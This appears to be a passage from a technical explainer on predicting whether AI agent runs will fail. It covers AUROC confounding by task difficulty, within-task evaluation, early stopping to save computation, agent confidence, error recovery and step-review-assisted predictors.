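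Outcome predictors take little computation to run. In *EarlyEval* (2026), two small statistical models, one for success and one for failure, score the record after every step, and the system ends the run once either model's confidence is high enough. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predict failure from a language model's internal activations as early as the first round. The user sets the minimum share of would-be successful runs that must continue past every stopping point. With that share at 90%, using several stopping points in sequence saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as using the best single one.

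Researchers usually score such predictors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Published AUROCs are often between 0.85 and 0.94, but *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) argues that these values mostly reflect differences between tasks.

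Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns every run of the first task a 10% risk of failure and every run of the second a 90% risk has an AUROC of 0.90. It uses no information from the individual runs, and it does no better than chance among runs of the same task. In the two single-model collections for which they report the share, more than 99.9% of the comparisons used to compute AUROC are between runs of different tasks. Mixing easy and hard tasks also makes it hard to infer hazards from success rates.

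They then compared only runs of the same task by the same model. The table shows, for three Llama models doing software repair, the AUROC of a predictor that saw the first turns of each run.

| Turns seen | All runs together | Runs of the same task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

In 67,074 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the score within tasks stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 even after 20 turns. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that stopping runs early is worthwhile only when this score is above about 0.84 to 0.93. If the risk scores of failing and successful runs are normally distributed with equal spread, a monitor that stops 5% of the runs that would have succeeded catches only 7% of the failing ones at an AUROC of 0.55, but 57% at 0.90.

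A predictor that only detects which tasks are hard is still useful for deciding which tasks to attempt or where to allocate computation. With a fixed budget, choosing tasks this way solved more of them than stopping runs early did. Ruan and colleagues' signal may partly reflect task difficulty, because after one round a run has had little time to differ from other runs of the same task.

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, report much better results within tasks. Given whole runs, their predictor reached an AUROC of up to 0.95 on customer-service tasks. It compares a run with finished runs of the same task whose outcomes are known, about 33 of them in the main test. It also works on unfinished runs. Using its predictions to stop runs early cut the computation for training an agent by up to 47% with little loss in performance.

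The results are compatible because the weaker predictors had no finished runs of the task to compare with and saw only the beginning of each run. In training, an agent attempts the same task many times, so finished runs are plentiful. A company that gives an agent a unique week-long project has none, and collecting 33 would take 33 weeks of comparable work. New models also make old data less useful. When Gill and colleagues trained their predictor on one language model's runs and tested it on another's, the average AUROC was 0.795, compared with 0.858 when the training and test runs came from the same model.

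An agent's own confidence is a poor substitute for such data. *Last Step Matters* (2026) finds that confidence in the middle of a long run is a weak predictor of the outcome, partly because agents switch to a different approach partway through. Confidence at the last step predicts the outcome better, so the paper recommends retrying after a run has finished instead of interrupting it.

Interrupting can also do harm, since agents often fix their own mistakes within a few steps. Duan and colleagues therefore tried to predict whether an agent would recover from an error it had just made. Their method was right in 74% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 56% to 67% for always guessing the more common outcome. It relied on knowing where each error was, which a reviewer would first have to find out. They also didn't test whether intervening helps when an agent isn't expected to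 recover.

An outcome predictor estimates the probability that a run will fail, but it doesn't identify which belief is wrong or how far back the agent should go. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) combines outcome prediction with step review by using the review to prepare the predictor's training data. In finished runs, reviewers mark the first serious error that the agent never corrected. The predictor then learns to treat the steps before that error in a failed run as sound rather than as signs of failure.
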